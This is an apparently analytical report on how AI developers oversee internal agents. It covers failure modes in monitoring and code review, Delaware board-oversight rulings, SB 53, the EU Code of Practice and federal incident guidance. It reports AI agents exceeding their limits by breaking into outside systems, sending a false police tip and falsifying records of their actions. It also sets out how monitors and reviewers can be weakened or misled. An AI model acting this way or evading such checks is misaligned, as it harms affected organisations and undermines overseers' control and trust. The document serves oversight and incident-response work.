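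Small declines in several checks can add up quickly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a faulty change has to get past the engineer, a reviewer and a monitor, and each independently misses 10% of faults. One fault in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each check weakens slightly and misses 20%, eight in 1,000 get through, even though each check still catches 80% and would not seem broken. In practice the checks are unlikely to be independent, so even more could get through.

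A new model can suddenly create a gap in oversight, because the monitoring rules, alert thresholds and reviewers' expectations all come from experience with the old model, and the new one may make different mistakes. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning gave monitors less useful information than that of earlier models. The risk is greatest when staff get a model before the company has finished testing it, which the safety officer in the generic developer may allow. The developer could reduce this risk by requiring updated monitoring rules before giving staff access.

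Reviewers also depend on the agent's own account of its work. The agent submits its code with an explanation of what it changed and why, which the reviewer usually reads before or alongside the code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the reviewer then tends to check whether the code does what the agent intended and may not ask whether it should do that at all. More time would not solve this, because even a careful reviewer starts from the agent's description.

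Suppose an agent removes a permission check and explains that another part of the program already performs it. A reviewer who reads this explanation before the code may look for the other check, find something similar and approve the change. Without the explanation, the reviewer would first notice that a safeguard had disappeared. This can happen without deception if the agent misjudges the check as redundant and reports its own assessment.

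The automated code reviewer can add to the problem. At the generic developer, a model screens the changes first and people act on its results, so they may start from two machine-written opinions. Both models may also overlook the same faults. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises similar concerns about people trusting automated output too much or tiring of alerts. It also criticises DeepMind's safety argument for not adequately explaining what human oversight would involve in practice.

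Developers should keep the agent's explanations, because investigators need them after an incident. But reviewers of security-critical code would do better to see the change and the engineer's original request first, write down any concerns, and only then read the agent's explanation. This takes longer, so a developer might reserve it for sensitive code and a random sample of the rest.

The same problem affects the company's code as a whole, but more slowly. Agents write code, tests and documentation, and later agents read these to learn how things are normally done. If an agent routinely forgets that a file might be empty, its tests will probably omit that case too. After a few months, people and agents may take the omission for the company's standard practice. A developer can limit this by having people write the most important tests, or at least decide what those tests must cover.

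These patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues did not observe any of them in a company. FRAM normally relies on watching people work, but they had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. The method also assumes that technical systems behave fairly predictably, and they had to set that assumption aside because an agent's output varies as much as a person's. It does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts to its controls. They dropped two other patterns, one because the safeguards they had assumed made it unrealistic and one because it was an ordinary software quality problem.

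### What auditors could track

The study measured no failure rates and, by design, did not rank the dangers it found. According to the paper, ranking them would require a developer's incident history and data on its monitoring and reviews. Other analysts might also model the generic developer differently and find other gaps. The paper is therefore most useful as a list of things to check inside a real company.

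A published policy can show that a control exists, but not whether it still works as well as it did last year. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors regularly collect operational figures. The last column of the table adds one way each figure could mislead.

| What to track | What a worsening figure could mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents' work that monitors examine | New kinds of work have started without monitoring | A high total can hide a gap in the riskiest work |
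| Time from alert to intervention | Alerts are waiting in a queue, or approval takes too long | An average hides the slowest cases |
| Number of agent-written changes compared with reviewers' capacity | Each change gets less attention | Some changes need only a quick look |
| Quality of a sample of reviews | Reviewers are missing more faults | A second reviewer who reads the same explanation may repeat the mistake |
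| Number and age of exceptions to permission and sandbox rules | Temporary exceptions have become permanent | The count falls if someone makes the exceptions part of the normal rules |

The review sample could also test whether the agent's explanations mislead reviewers. An auditor could include some changes with known faults and give the same changes to two groups of reviewers, one with the explanations and one without. If the group without explanations found clearly more of the faults, the developer would have good reason to change when reviewers read the explanations.

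Some of these figures would help an attacker, particularly a list of current exceptions to the sandbox rules. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose giving the public totals or redacted figures, and giving the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. The auditor could ask who approved each exception and who is supposed to review it. If nobody at the company can answer, the responsibility is unassigned inside the company as well as in its public documents.

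## Court rulings on safety information that did not reach the board

A company's board can assign a safety task that nobody is responsible for, but only if someone tells the directors about it. The board supervises the executives but learns most of what it knows about the company from them. Since 1996, courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, have worked out what directors must do to make sure they hear about serious problems. The leading cases concern medical payments, ice cream, aircraft and harassment at a restaurant chain, but the duty also applies to the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic.

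Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware public benefit corporations. OpenAI Group runs OpenAI's business under the control of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Both companies are based in San Francisco, but US courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to directors' duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, but they still owe the ordinary duty of oversight.

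### The duty to set up a reporting system

*In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996) gave this duty its modern form. Allen headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about how companies are run. Caremark, a health care provider, had paid about $250 million after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its stockholders brought a derivative suit, meaning they sued on the company's behalf and any money recovered would go to the company. They argued that the directors had failed to supervise the staff and should cover the loss.

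A 1963 Delaware Supreme Court ruling favoured the directors. It held that directors need not run a "system of espionage" to find wrongdoing they have no reason to suspect. Allen agreed that directors may assume their employees are honest. But he reasoned that a board can't supervise a company without timely information, so directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system they consider adequate. He left the level of detail to their business judgment and accepted that no system would catch everything.

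The Delaware Supreme Court endorsed this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Stockholders can bring two kinds of claim under it. In a no-system claim, they argue that the directors made no real attempt to set up reporting on a central risk. In a red-flags claim, they argue that the directors received warnings and consciously ignored them. Both claims require bad faith. Delaware law treats bad faith as disloyalty to the company, so a company's charter cannot waive damages for it, although it can waive damages for directors' carelessness.

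### Blue Bell: test results that stayed with management

In early 2015, ice cream made by Blue Bell caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran short of cash and had to accept investment on terms that reduced the value of existing stockholders' shares, and one of those stockholders sued.

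In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) compared what managers knew with the board's minutes. The table follows that comparison, which is based on the stockholder's complaint and the company records he had obtained.

| Date | What management had | What the board heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Five positive tests for listeria | Nothing about listeria |
| 20 and 24 January 2014 | Positive results from an outside laboratory for the Oklahoma plant | Nothing about them on 29 January |
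| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and three results for coliform bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and "a good report" from a Texas environmental agency |
| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests, ten by the end of the year | An outside sanitation audit had gone well |
| 13 to 19 February 2015 | Notice that Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples, and a positive company test | Nothing about listeria on 19 February |
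| 23 to 25 February 2015 | A limited recall was under way | Regulators were working on the recall, and more information would follow |

The board therefore first discussed the problem 13 months after the laboratory results of January 2014. Regulators had been citing Blue Bell's plants since 2009 for faults such as condensation dripping into ice cream cartons, and the complaint alleged that the board had not received those findings either.

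The lower court had dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, used an outside laboratory and underwent regular government inspections, so the judge thought the stockholder was really complaining that the controls had worked badly. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because all of these controls reported to management. Strine relied on the absence of three arrangements at board level:

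- No board committee was responsible for food safety.
- No procedure required managers to keep the board informed of food safety practices, risks or reports.
- The board had no schedule, such as quarterly or twice a year, for considering food safety.

The minutes supported the same conclusion because they showed no regular discussion of food safety and no sign that managers had passed on the alarming results. The directors replied that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Strine answered that managers mention operations at almost any board meeting, so the duty would mean nothing if such briefings satisfied it. The duty required directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central compliance risks, and food safety was plainly one of them for a company that sold almost nothing but ice cream.

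Blue Bell's chief executive, Paul Kruse, was also on the board and became its chairman in 2014. He had received some of the inspection findings, but the court still treated the board as uninformed. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic are also directors, and telling them about a dangerous test result would likewise not amount to telling the board.

### Boeing: a risk committee that did not discuss aircraft safety

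Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both crashes, new software that relied on a single faulty sensor had pushed the aircraft's nose down. Stockholders sued Boeing's directors and several executives over the billions of dollars the company lost.

Boeing's board had far more structure than Blue Bell's, with five committees, including an Audit Committee responsible for risk and compliance in general. But *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) found from the complaint and its documents that no committee was specifically assigned to oversee aircraft safety. The Audit Committee's yearly updates on compliance risk did not cover aircraft safety. From the 737 MAX's development to its grounding in 2019, the committee never mentioned the aircraft's safety or asked for a presentation on it. A former director had said that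 the board had no tools for overseeing safety.

Other parts of the company had plenty of safety information. In 2013, the US aviation regulator grounded another Boeing model, the 787, after battery fires. Accident investigators then found that Boeing had made unfounded claims about the battery system in its safety assessments. By 2015 the company faced 13 pending or potential enforcement cases over quality control, safety procedures and manufacturing errors, and that December it agreed to pay $12 million and improve its compliance. Boeing also had a chief engineer responsible for safety, who reported to the chief executive. The head of compliance reported to both the chief executive and the board's Audit Committee, but aircraft safety was not on the committee's agenda.

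Zurn let both kinds of claim against the directors go ahead. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the stockholders had adequately alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the first crash and the second. Before the first crash, the directors could say that nobody had told them about a danger, but that was itself evidence that the board lacked a system for overseeing safety. Afterwards they knew that a new aircraft had crashed, and the question became how they had responded.

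The no-system claim is a useful warning for an AI developer that already has a risk committee, because the committee might receive detailed reports on intrusions by outsiders but none on misbehaviour by the company's own agents. At OpenAI, a report limited to security incidents would have left out the German wiki.

### McDonald's: officers who stand between staff and the board

Directors depend on executives for information. In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* became the first in Delaware to hold expressly that officers who are not directors owe the same duty of oversight as directors. Stockholders had sued David Fairhurst, the restaurant chain's former head of human resources, alleging that he ignored widespread sexual harassment and took part in misconduct himself. The court rejected his argument that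 Delaware law did not recognise oversight claims against officers.

The judge, Travis Laster, disagreed. He pointed out that a board depends on the officers who run the company day to day for timely information. The duty covers matters within an officer's own area of responsibility (Duane Morris, 2023), and harassment complaints were clearly in Fairhurst's area. At an AI developer, a head of security would have to make a good-faith effort to learn about break-ins by agents, while a head of sales normally would not. If the developer has not assigned a task, such as following up on messages between agents, each officer could argue that it was outside their area.

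The duty may be hard to enforce, though. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the rest of the case on 1 March 2023. A claim for harm to the company belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Stockholders can take over that decision only if they show that the board can't make it impartially. Once the claims against McDonald's directors had failed, the board could decide whether to pursue Fairhurst. The claims against Boeing's officers had failed for a similar reason. An officer who breaches the duty may therefore never face trial if the directors prefer not to sue.

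### What the duty leaves open

None of these rulings followed a trial. In the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, the judges assumed the specific allegations were true and asked whether they would support a claim. Boeing's directors later agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, according to JD Supra, so no court decided whether they had acted in bad faith. Allen's opinion only approved a settlement. He considered the claims against Caremark's directors "extremely weak" because the company already had a guide to lawful contracts, internal audits and a confidential hotline for employees.

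Stockholders usually lose these suits when the board has some working reporting system. One of Strine's examples is *Stone v. Ritter*, in which a bank had paid $50 million because employees failed to comply with a law on suspicious transactions. The suit failed because the directors had approved procedures and received regular reports. Another is a case against General Motors, which failed even though customers had died, because the plaintiffs argued that an existing reporting system should have been better. In a 2023 decision quoted by Morris James, the court said such claims "should be reserved for extreme events".

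Allen defended the high bar. If judges could hold directors personally liable whenever a system failed, he argued, capable people would be less willing to join boards. Judges would also assess the system in hindsight, when the missed warning looks obvious. These concerns are reasonable, but under the high bar courts examine directors' effort and largely ignore results. A board could probably satisfy the duty with a safety committee that meets every quarter and reads reports on tests that ended weeks earlier. The duty doesn't specify the minimum share of sessions a monitor must read or how quickly someone must stop a dangerous run.

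The company must also have been harmed. Zurn acknowledged that the primary victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but the case concerned Boeing's losses. Hugging Face or the Australian government could not use this duty to sue OpenAI's directors unless they were stockholders. An incident that hurts only outsiders and costs the developer little, such as the false police tip, gives stockholders almost nothing to recover. Stockholders would also have to show that the failure of oversight caused the loss.

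### Would it cover the behaviour of AI agents?

No Delaware court appears to have applied the board's duty of oversight to an AI developer's supervision of its own models, but the argument for doing so is fairly strong. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models about as heavily as Blue Bell did on ice cream, and customers who give an agent access to their files need to trust it. A board that never asked how the company monitors its agents would closely resemble Blue Bell's board.

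The main difficulty in applying these rulings to AI developers is that Blue Bell and Boeing had specialised regulators and detailed safety rules. An inspector's written finding is an unusually clear red flag. Allen wrote that a reporting system should cover both legal compliance and business performance, but claims about ordinary business risk have had little success. Strine mentions the failed case against Citigroup, which had lost billions on subprime mortgages. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* describes the duty in terms of key compliance risks. A judge might therefore see a decision to test a model quickly as an ordinary business choice, even if it turned out badly. Directors could not use that defence as easily if they had learned that agents were breaking into other organisations' computers, because unauthorised access can be a crime.

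Much depends on when OpenAI's directors learned of its incidents. According to employees quoted by *The New York Times*, executives received warnings about unmonitored tests, but that alone doesn't establish what the board knew. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and from then on no director could plausibly have been unaware of the danger. How the directors responded then matters more, as it did at Boeing after the first crash. A court would want to know whether they asked for a search for similar cases, and whether anyone told them about the Medicare breach that the security team had documented by 12 August.

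OpenAI has a safety committee, which makes it harder to bring a claim that the directors had no system for learning about safety problems. But the committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and stockholders of OpenAI Group would be suing OpenAI Group's directors. The company would need to show that what the committee learns also reaches those directors. This may be easy if the same people sit on both boards, but the minutes should still record that the directors received the information.

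Board minutes could decide a case. The Blue Bell stockholder's suit was able to proceed because he had used his right to inspect company records and found almost nothing about food safety. A developer can prepare for such an inspection, and keep its directors better informed, by listing the events that executives must report to the board whether or not they consider them important. The list could include an agent entering an outside system, a frontier test running without its planned monitoring, and executives rejecting a written warning from staff. It should also require bad results to be reported alongside good ones, since Blue Bell's directors heard about a successful audit in a year with ten positive tests for listeria.

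## What laws require and federal guidance advises

Delaware's duty of oversight leaves directors to decide what information they need and how often. Lawmakers and agencies have since written more specific rules for AI developers. Three of these affect what a company records and reports: a California law, an EU code of practice and US federal guidelines.

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has required the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents to the state. In Europe the binding law is the AI Act. Developers can show that they comply with it by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes, by other means. The Code's safety and security chapter concerns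 only the few companies whose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm).

On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary guidelines with ten practices for handling incidents while a company trains or tests AI agents. The agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The guidelines' title uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are not limited to machines that outperform people. The table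 follows a law firm's summary in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls on agents. 2. Get staff and procedures ready for an incident |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Contain or shut down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before agents resume |
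| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public |

### Which internal activities are covered

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold well after its first training run. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

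Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish the report that accompanies a new release if only its staff use the model. But the developer's published plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally.

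The law doesn't define "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out in their paper on how far such laws reach into internal use. They ask whether the test is the length of use, the volume, or how much the company relies on the results. OpenAI's long-running model could have met the test or failed it, because the model worked for very long periods but only a limited group of staff had access.

Catastrophic risk is a narrow category too. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

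- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A break-in that costs another company $10 million falls far below this threshold.

An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as prescribing no particular standards. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company that promises to monitor every evaluation therefore takes on a legal risk that a rival with a vaguer framework avoids.

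The position in the EU is harder to work out because the AI Act applies to general-purpose models placed on the market, which seems to exclude a model that only its developer uses. Kwon and Casper argue from the Act's introductory text that a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can include using it itself. Internal models usually need tools and permissions before anyone can work with them, so most would qualify. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think this covers a system that speeds up commercial development. Their reading is plausible, though it relies on an introductory passage and the boundaries are still untested.

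Companies that sign the Code agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But they must give the regulator a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect the regulator to see mainly a general description of procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their other argument, since a model that legally counts as placed on the market would presumably need the detailed report too.

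The federal practices avoid this problem by addressing training and evaluation directly. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA is thinking particularly of agents that a company has not yet deployed and is running with reduced safeguards. The agents in OpenAI's July hacking tests fit that description almost exactly.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and the EU Code. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might circumvent oversight. It doesn't specify which cases. A separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers OpenAI's own approach to severe risks and can go further than the law requires.

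### Which records a developer must keep

The only retention period in SB 53 concerns redactions. A developer that redacts part of a published document must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require developers to keep transcripts or logs, but a large developer that promises in its framework to keep them must do so.

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets out in writing. The Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal for these summaries and for incident reports from developers and the public. The office must let only staff who need the information see the summaries, which are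 exempt from the state's public records law.

A developer has to send the state only the summary. Kwon and Casper object that the state gets neither the test data behind it nor any independent way to check it. If a developer reports no sign of agents evading oversight, its monitors may have examined every internal session or hardly any. Including the share of sessions they examined would help the state tell which is true.

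The Code covers more records and sets longer retention periods. Signatories keep descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after it goes on the market, and documentation of serious incidents for at least five. They also track the key decisions in their risk assessments so they can show them to the regulator on request. But a description of an evaluation is not a record of what the agents did in it, so a developer could keep a test report for ten years and delete the underlying transcripts after a month.

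The federal practices call for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which an investigator could reconstruct an agent's session, including its tool calls and reasoning. With such logs, METR would not have had to estimate the times of individual actions when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

After an incident, the developer should also keep as much of the following as the investigation needs:

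- the model's weights and any intermediate checkpoints, which are saved versions from during training
- the training or test environment
- logs from the sandbox and the network
- actions and tool calls that a safeguard rejected

Checkpoints let investigators rerun the model as it was at the time, since a later version might behave differently after further training. Rejected actions show what an agent tried to do, even if it failed.

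The National Law Review recommends that companies reconcile the advice to keep these records with their deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident happens. A developer that deletes sessions automatically after 30 days needs someone who can suspend deletion at short notice, including at weekends. The article also recommends conducting investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the company can keep them confidential in court. This is ordinary legal caution, but it could prevent people harmed by an incident from seeing the most candid account of it. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the factual timeline separate from its lawyers' advice.

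For monitoring, the guidance first advises developers to set out in writing what each agent may do and where. A monitor for OpenAI's July hacking tests would have needed this information. The developer should then monitor four layers: the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs. The agencies also suggest planting canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. The developer should also have people and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses.

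In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance's four layers leave out identity, which covers accounts, access tokens and grants of permission. An agent uses an online service through an account or an access token, a digital pass that shows the service what its holder may do. Identity records are valuable because the service, not the agent, creates them. If every agent has its own account, they also show whether an agent or an engineer acted.

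The writer works for a security vendor, but others have raised the same issue. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May, attended by more than 400 people, discussed the need for better control of the accounts and credentials that agents use. The federal practices partly address identity by telling developers to revoke any credentials an agent has accessed and referring to earlier advice on protecting tokens. NIST can still fill the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to examine how logging should change for AI systems, which could lead to an update of its general guidance on managing logs.

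### Which incidents a developer must report

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

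Only the fourth kind can cover an event that hasn't harmed anyone yet. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report can be short. It includes the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether the incident involved internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours, as Kwon and Casper note.

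The Code's deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that the company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports include the chain of events, the model's part in it and an analysis of the root cause. Kwon and Casper read these duties as applying throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it.

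The federal definition is much broader. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that an operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The rules can be explicit or implicit, and an incident can occur even if nobody is hurt. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. At OpenAI, an agent ran a command that would have killed every process it could reach if the command had not timed out. That event would very probably count as a near miss.

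The next table applies these definitions to five events from 2026. Its results are estimates based on what the companies have disclosed, not legal findings.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the EU Code? | Federal control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use an OpenAI server as a message board | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Unlikely | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
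| An agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Unlikely | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
| Agents fill a German wiki with messages | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably |
| An Anthropic model sends the police a false tip | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if it broke an implicit rule |

SB 53 would probably have missed all five. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers an autonomous cyberattack only in combination with mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack would most likely have been reportable, if at all, as deception of the developer. METR did find that some agents had falsified records of their actions, but in small and obvious tests, which hardly shows the materially higher risk of catastrophe that the law requires. Because the law is aimed at disasters and their clearest precursors, it will miss most of the incidents from which a developer could learn.

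Even where a reporting deadline applies, the report may not go to the people affected. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If the Code's five-day limit applied, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. But that report would have gone to European regulators, who could not take the breached portal offline. SB 53 likewise requires a report to the state and, in an emergency, to an authority with jurisdiction, but creates no general duty to tell the owner of the damaged system.

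Under the federal practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. An earlier exchange of this kind would have helped both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Developers should also meet any legal reporting duties, such as those for cybersecurity incidents, and then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which system it damaged.

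The Californian and European reporting deadlines both begin when the developer learns of an incident, so neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the Medicare case. They also give companies an incentive to monitor less, because a company that discovers fewer incidents has fewer deadlines to meet. Reporting laws work much better when developers are also required to monitor for incidents.

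The federal definition refers to "uninstructed" actions. The agencies treat an agent's misbehavior as instructed if it was caused by orders from a malicious web page or by a hidden fault that someone planted in the model. This distinction is useful for research because a model that was tricked needs a different repair from one that departed from its task unprompted. But responders often can't tell in the first hour which of these happened, so they should preserve the same evidence in both cases.

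Part of the TechRadar article's second criticism is that the cause of an incident hardly matters at first to the organisation it affects. The article counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and says about half reached an outside party. None of the harmed organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, yet the guidance is written mainly for organisations that do. This is a fair description of the audience. The agencies did consider victims in what they tell developers about notification, but there is a gap in the advice for victims themselves.

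Log retention is the most practical part of that advice. According to the article, many organisations keep their audit logs for 90 days. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip 81 days after it arrived, so a 90-day limit would have left them nine days to save the evidence. Services Australia would have had about a week. The article reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and by then 90-day logs of the break-ins would have been gone. The article recommends that organisations keep these logs for longer and put notification terms into their contracts with AI suppliers. But contracts wouldn't have helped the administrator of the German wiki, who had no dealings with OpenAI.

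### From employees to officers and directors

SB 53 is more useful for getting warnings to a company's leaders. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers. It must update the person who reports every month on the investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer doesn't have to share that report with the person accused.

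The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about unmonitored tests did so by email, and the executives could answer without telling the board. A report through the anonymous channel would have had to reach the directors within about three months, together with the company's response. That is far too slow to stop a test, but the directors would learn of the warning even if executives had rejected it. There would also be a record that the directors were told, which could matter under their general duty of oversight.

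The channel is open only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices agents exchanging messages on a message board may not be one of them, although California's general whistleblower protections still apply. The engineer might also doubt that the message board poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. A developer can easily fix this by opening the channel to all staff and contractors and accepting reports of lesser concerns.

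Covered employees may also report outside the channel. The law forbids developers from punishing them for reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, as long as they have reasonable cause. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

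The EU Code focuses on who is responsible. Signatories commit to assigning four tasks: overseeing how the company handles systemic risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. To meet this commitment, a company can, among other things, give oversight to a board committee and put an executive who doesn't also run research or products in charge of support and monitoring. This separation would help when the company has to decide whether to pause a popular internal model, because the pause wouldn't hurt the executive's own project.

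OpenAI's framework shows how one company puts these duties into practice. It has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which a case moves through the following steps:

1. **Detection.** The company may learn of a problem from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator, the press, or a review of activity on or off its own platform.
2. **Triage.** Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams.
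3. **Response.** A response team contains the incident if necessary and establishes its cause, scope and effects.
4. **Follow-up.** The company works on the underlying causes and may write a retrospective.
5. **Outside reporting.** OpenAI checks whether a law requires a report, and whether it should contact anyone else.

The last step covered the wiki's administrator and Services Australia because it includes contact that no law requires. The framework dates from 28 May, before the Medicare break-in, so OpenAI already had a procedure for considering whether to contact them. But the procedure set no deadline for deciding on outreach beyond the company's legal duties.

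OpenAI also keeps a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. Separate plans make sense when an intruder attacks the company, but an incident in which an AI agent breaks into another organisation falls under both. One person should then be responsible for the whole case, because otherwise each team may assume that the other is reporting the incident.

The framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Seven officers and bodies, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer, may propose changes to the framework. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board.

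The document is much less precise about incidents. It refers to response teams but doesn't specify, by job title, who can stop a model, decide that an incident is reportable or call an affected organisation. Carlucci and colleagues found the same kind of gap in their hazard analysis. The document also promises incident response every day of the year, yet in late October OpenAI's monitors could page staff about evaluations only in working hours, which limits the use of having responders on call at night.

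When OpenAI decides that a model's remaining risks are acceptable, it documents why and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This smaller provision deserves wider use, since an overseer could turn the conditions into alerts. For example, if OpenAI had approved a test on the assumption that agents couldn't reach the internet, the first outside connection would show that the approval no longer applied.

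### Stopping an agent and starting it again

California doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models. An earlier version of the bill would only have required them to disclose information about their shutdown capability, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. That version would also have required annual independent audits from 2030. The final law contains neither requirement, and developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors and how they respond to critical incidents.

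The federal practices call for a way to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. They advise developers to shut down affected sessions automatically, pause similar agents and investigate whether those agents were involved. They also call for a policy of shutting agents down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. In the October case, OpenAI's monitor kept recording findings after its alerts had stopped, and such a policy could have halted the work until the alerts were restored. The policy would sometimes stop harmless jobs because of a technical fault, so a developer might apply it first to agents with access to sensitive systems.

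The agencies also recommend that people verify the key facts of an incident and that models from a different family than the one involved cross-check them. This would have helped METR and Redwood Research, who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts, including some of its own. But OpenAI would have had to let a rival's product read its confidential transcripts or run an open model on its own computers.

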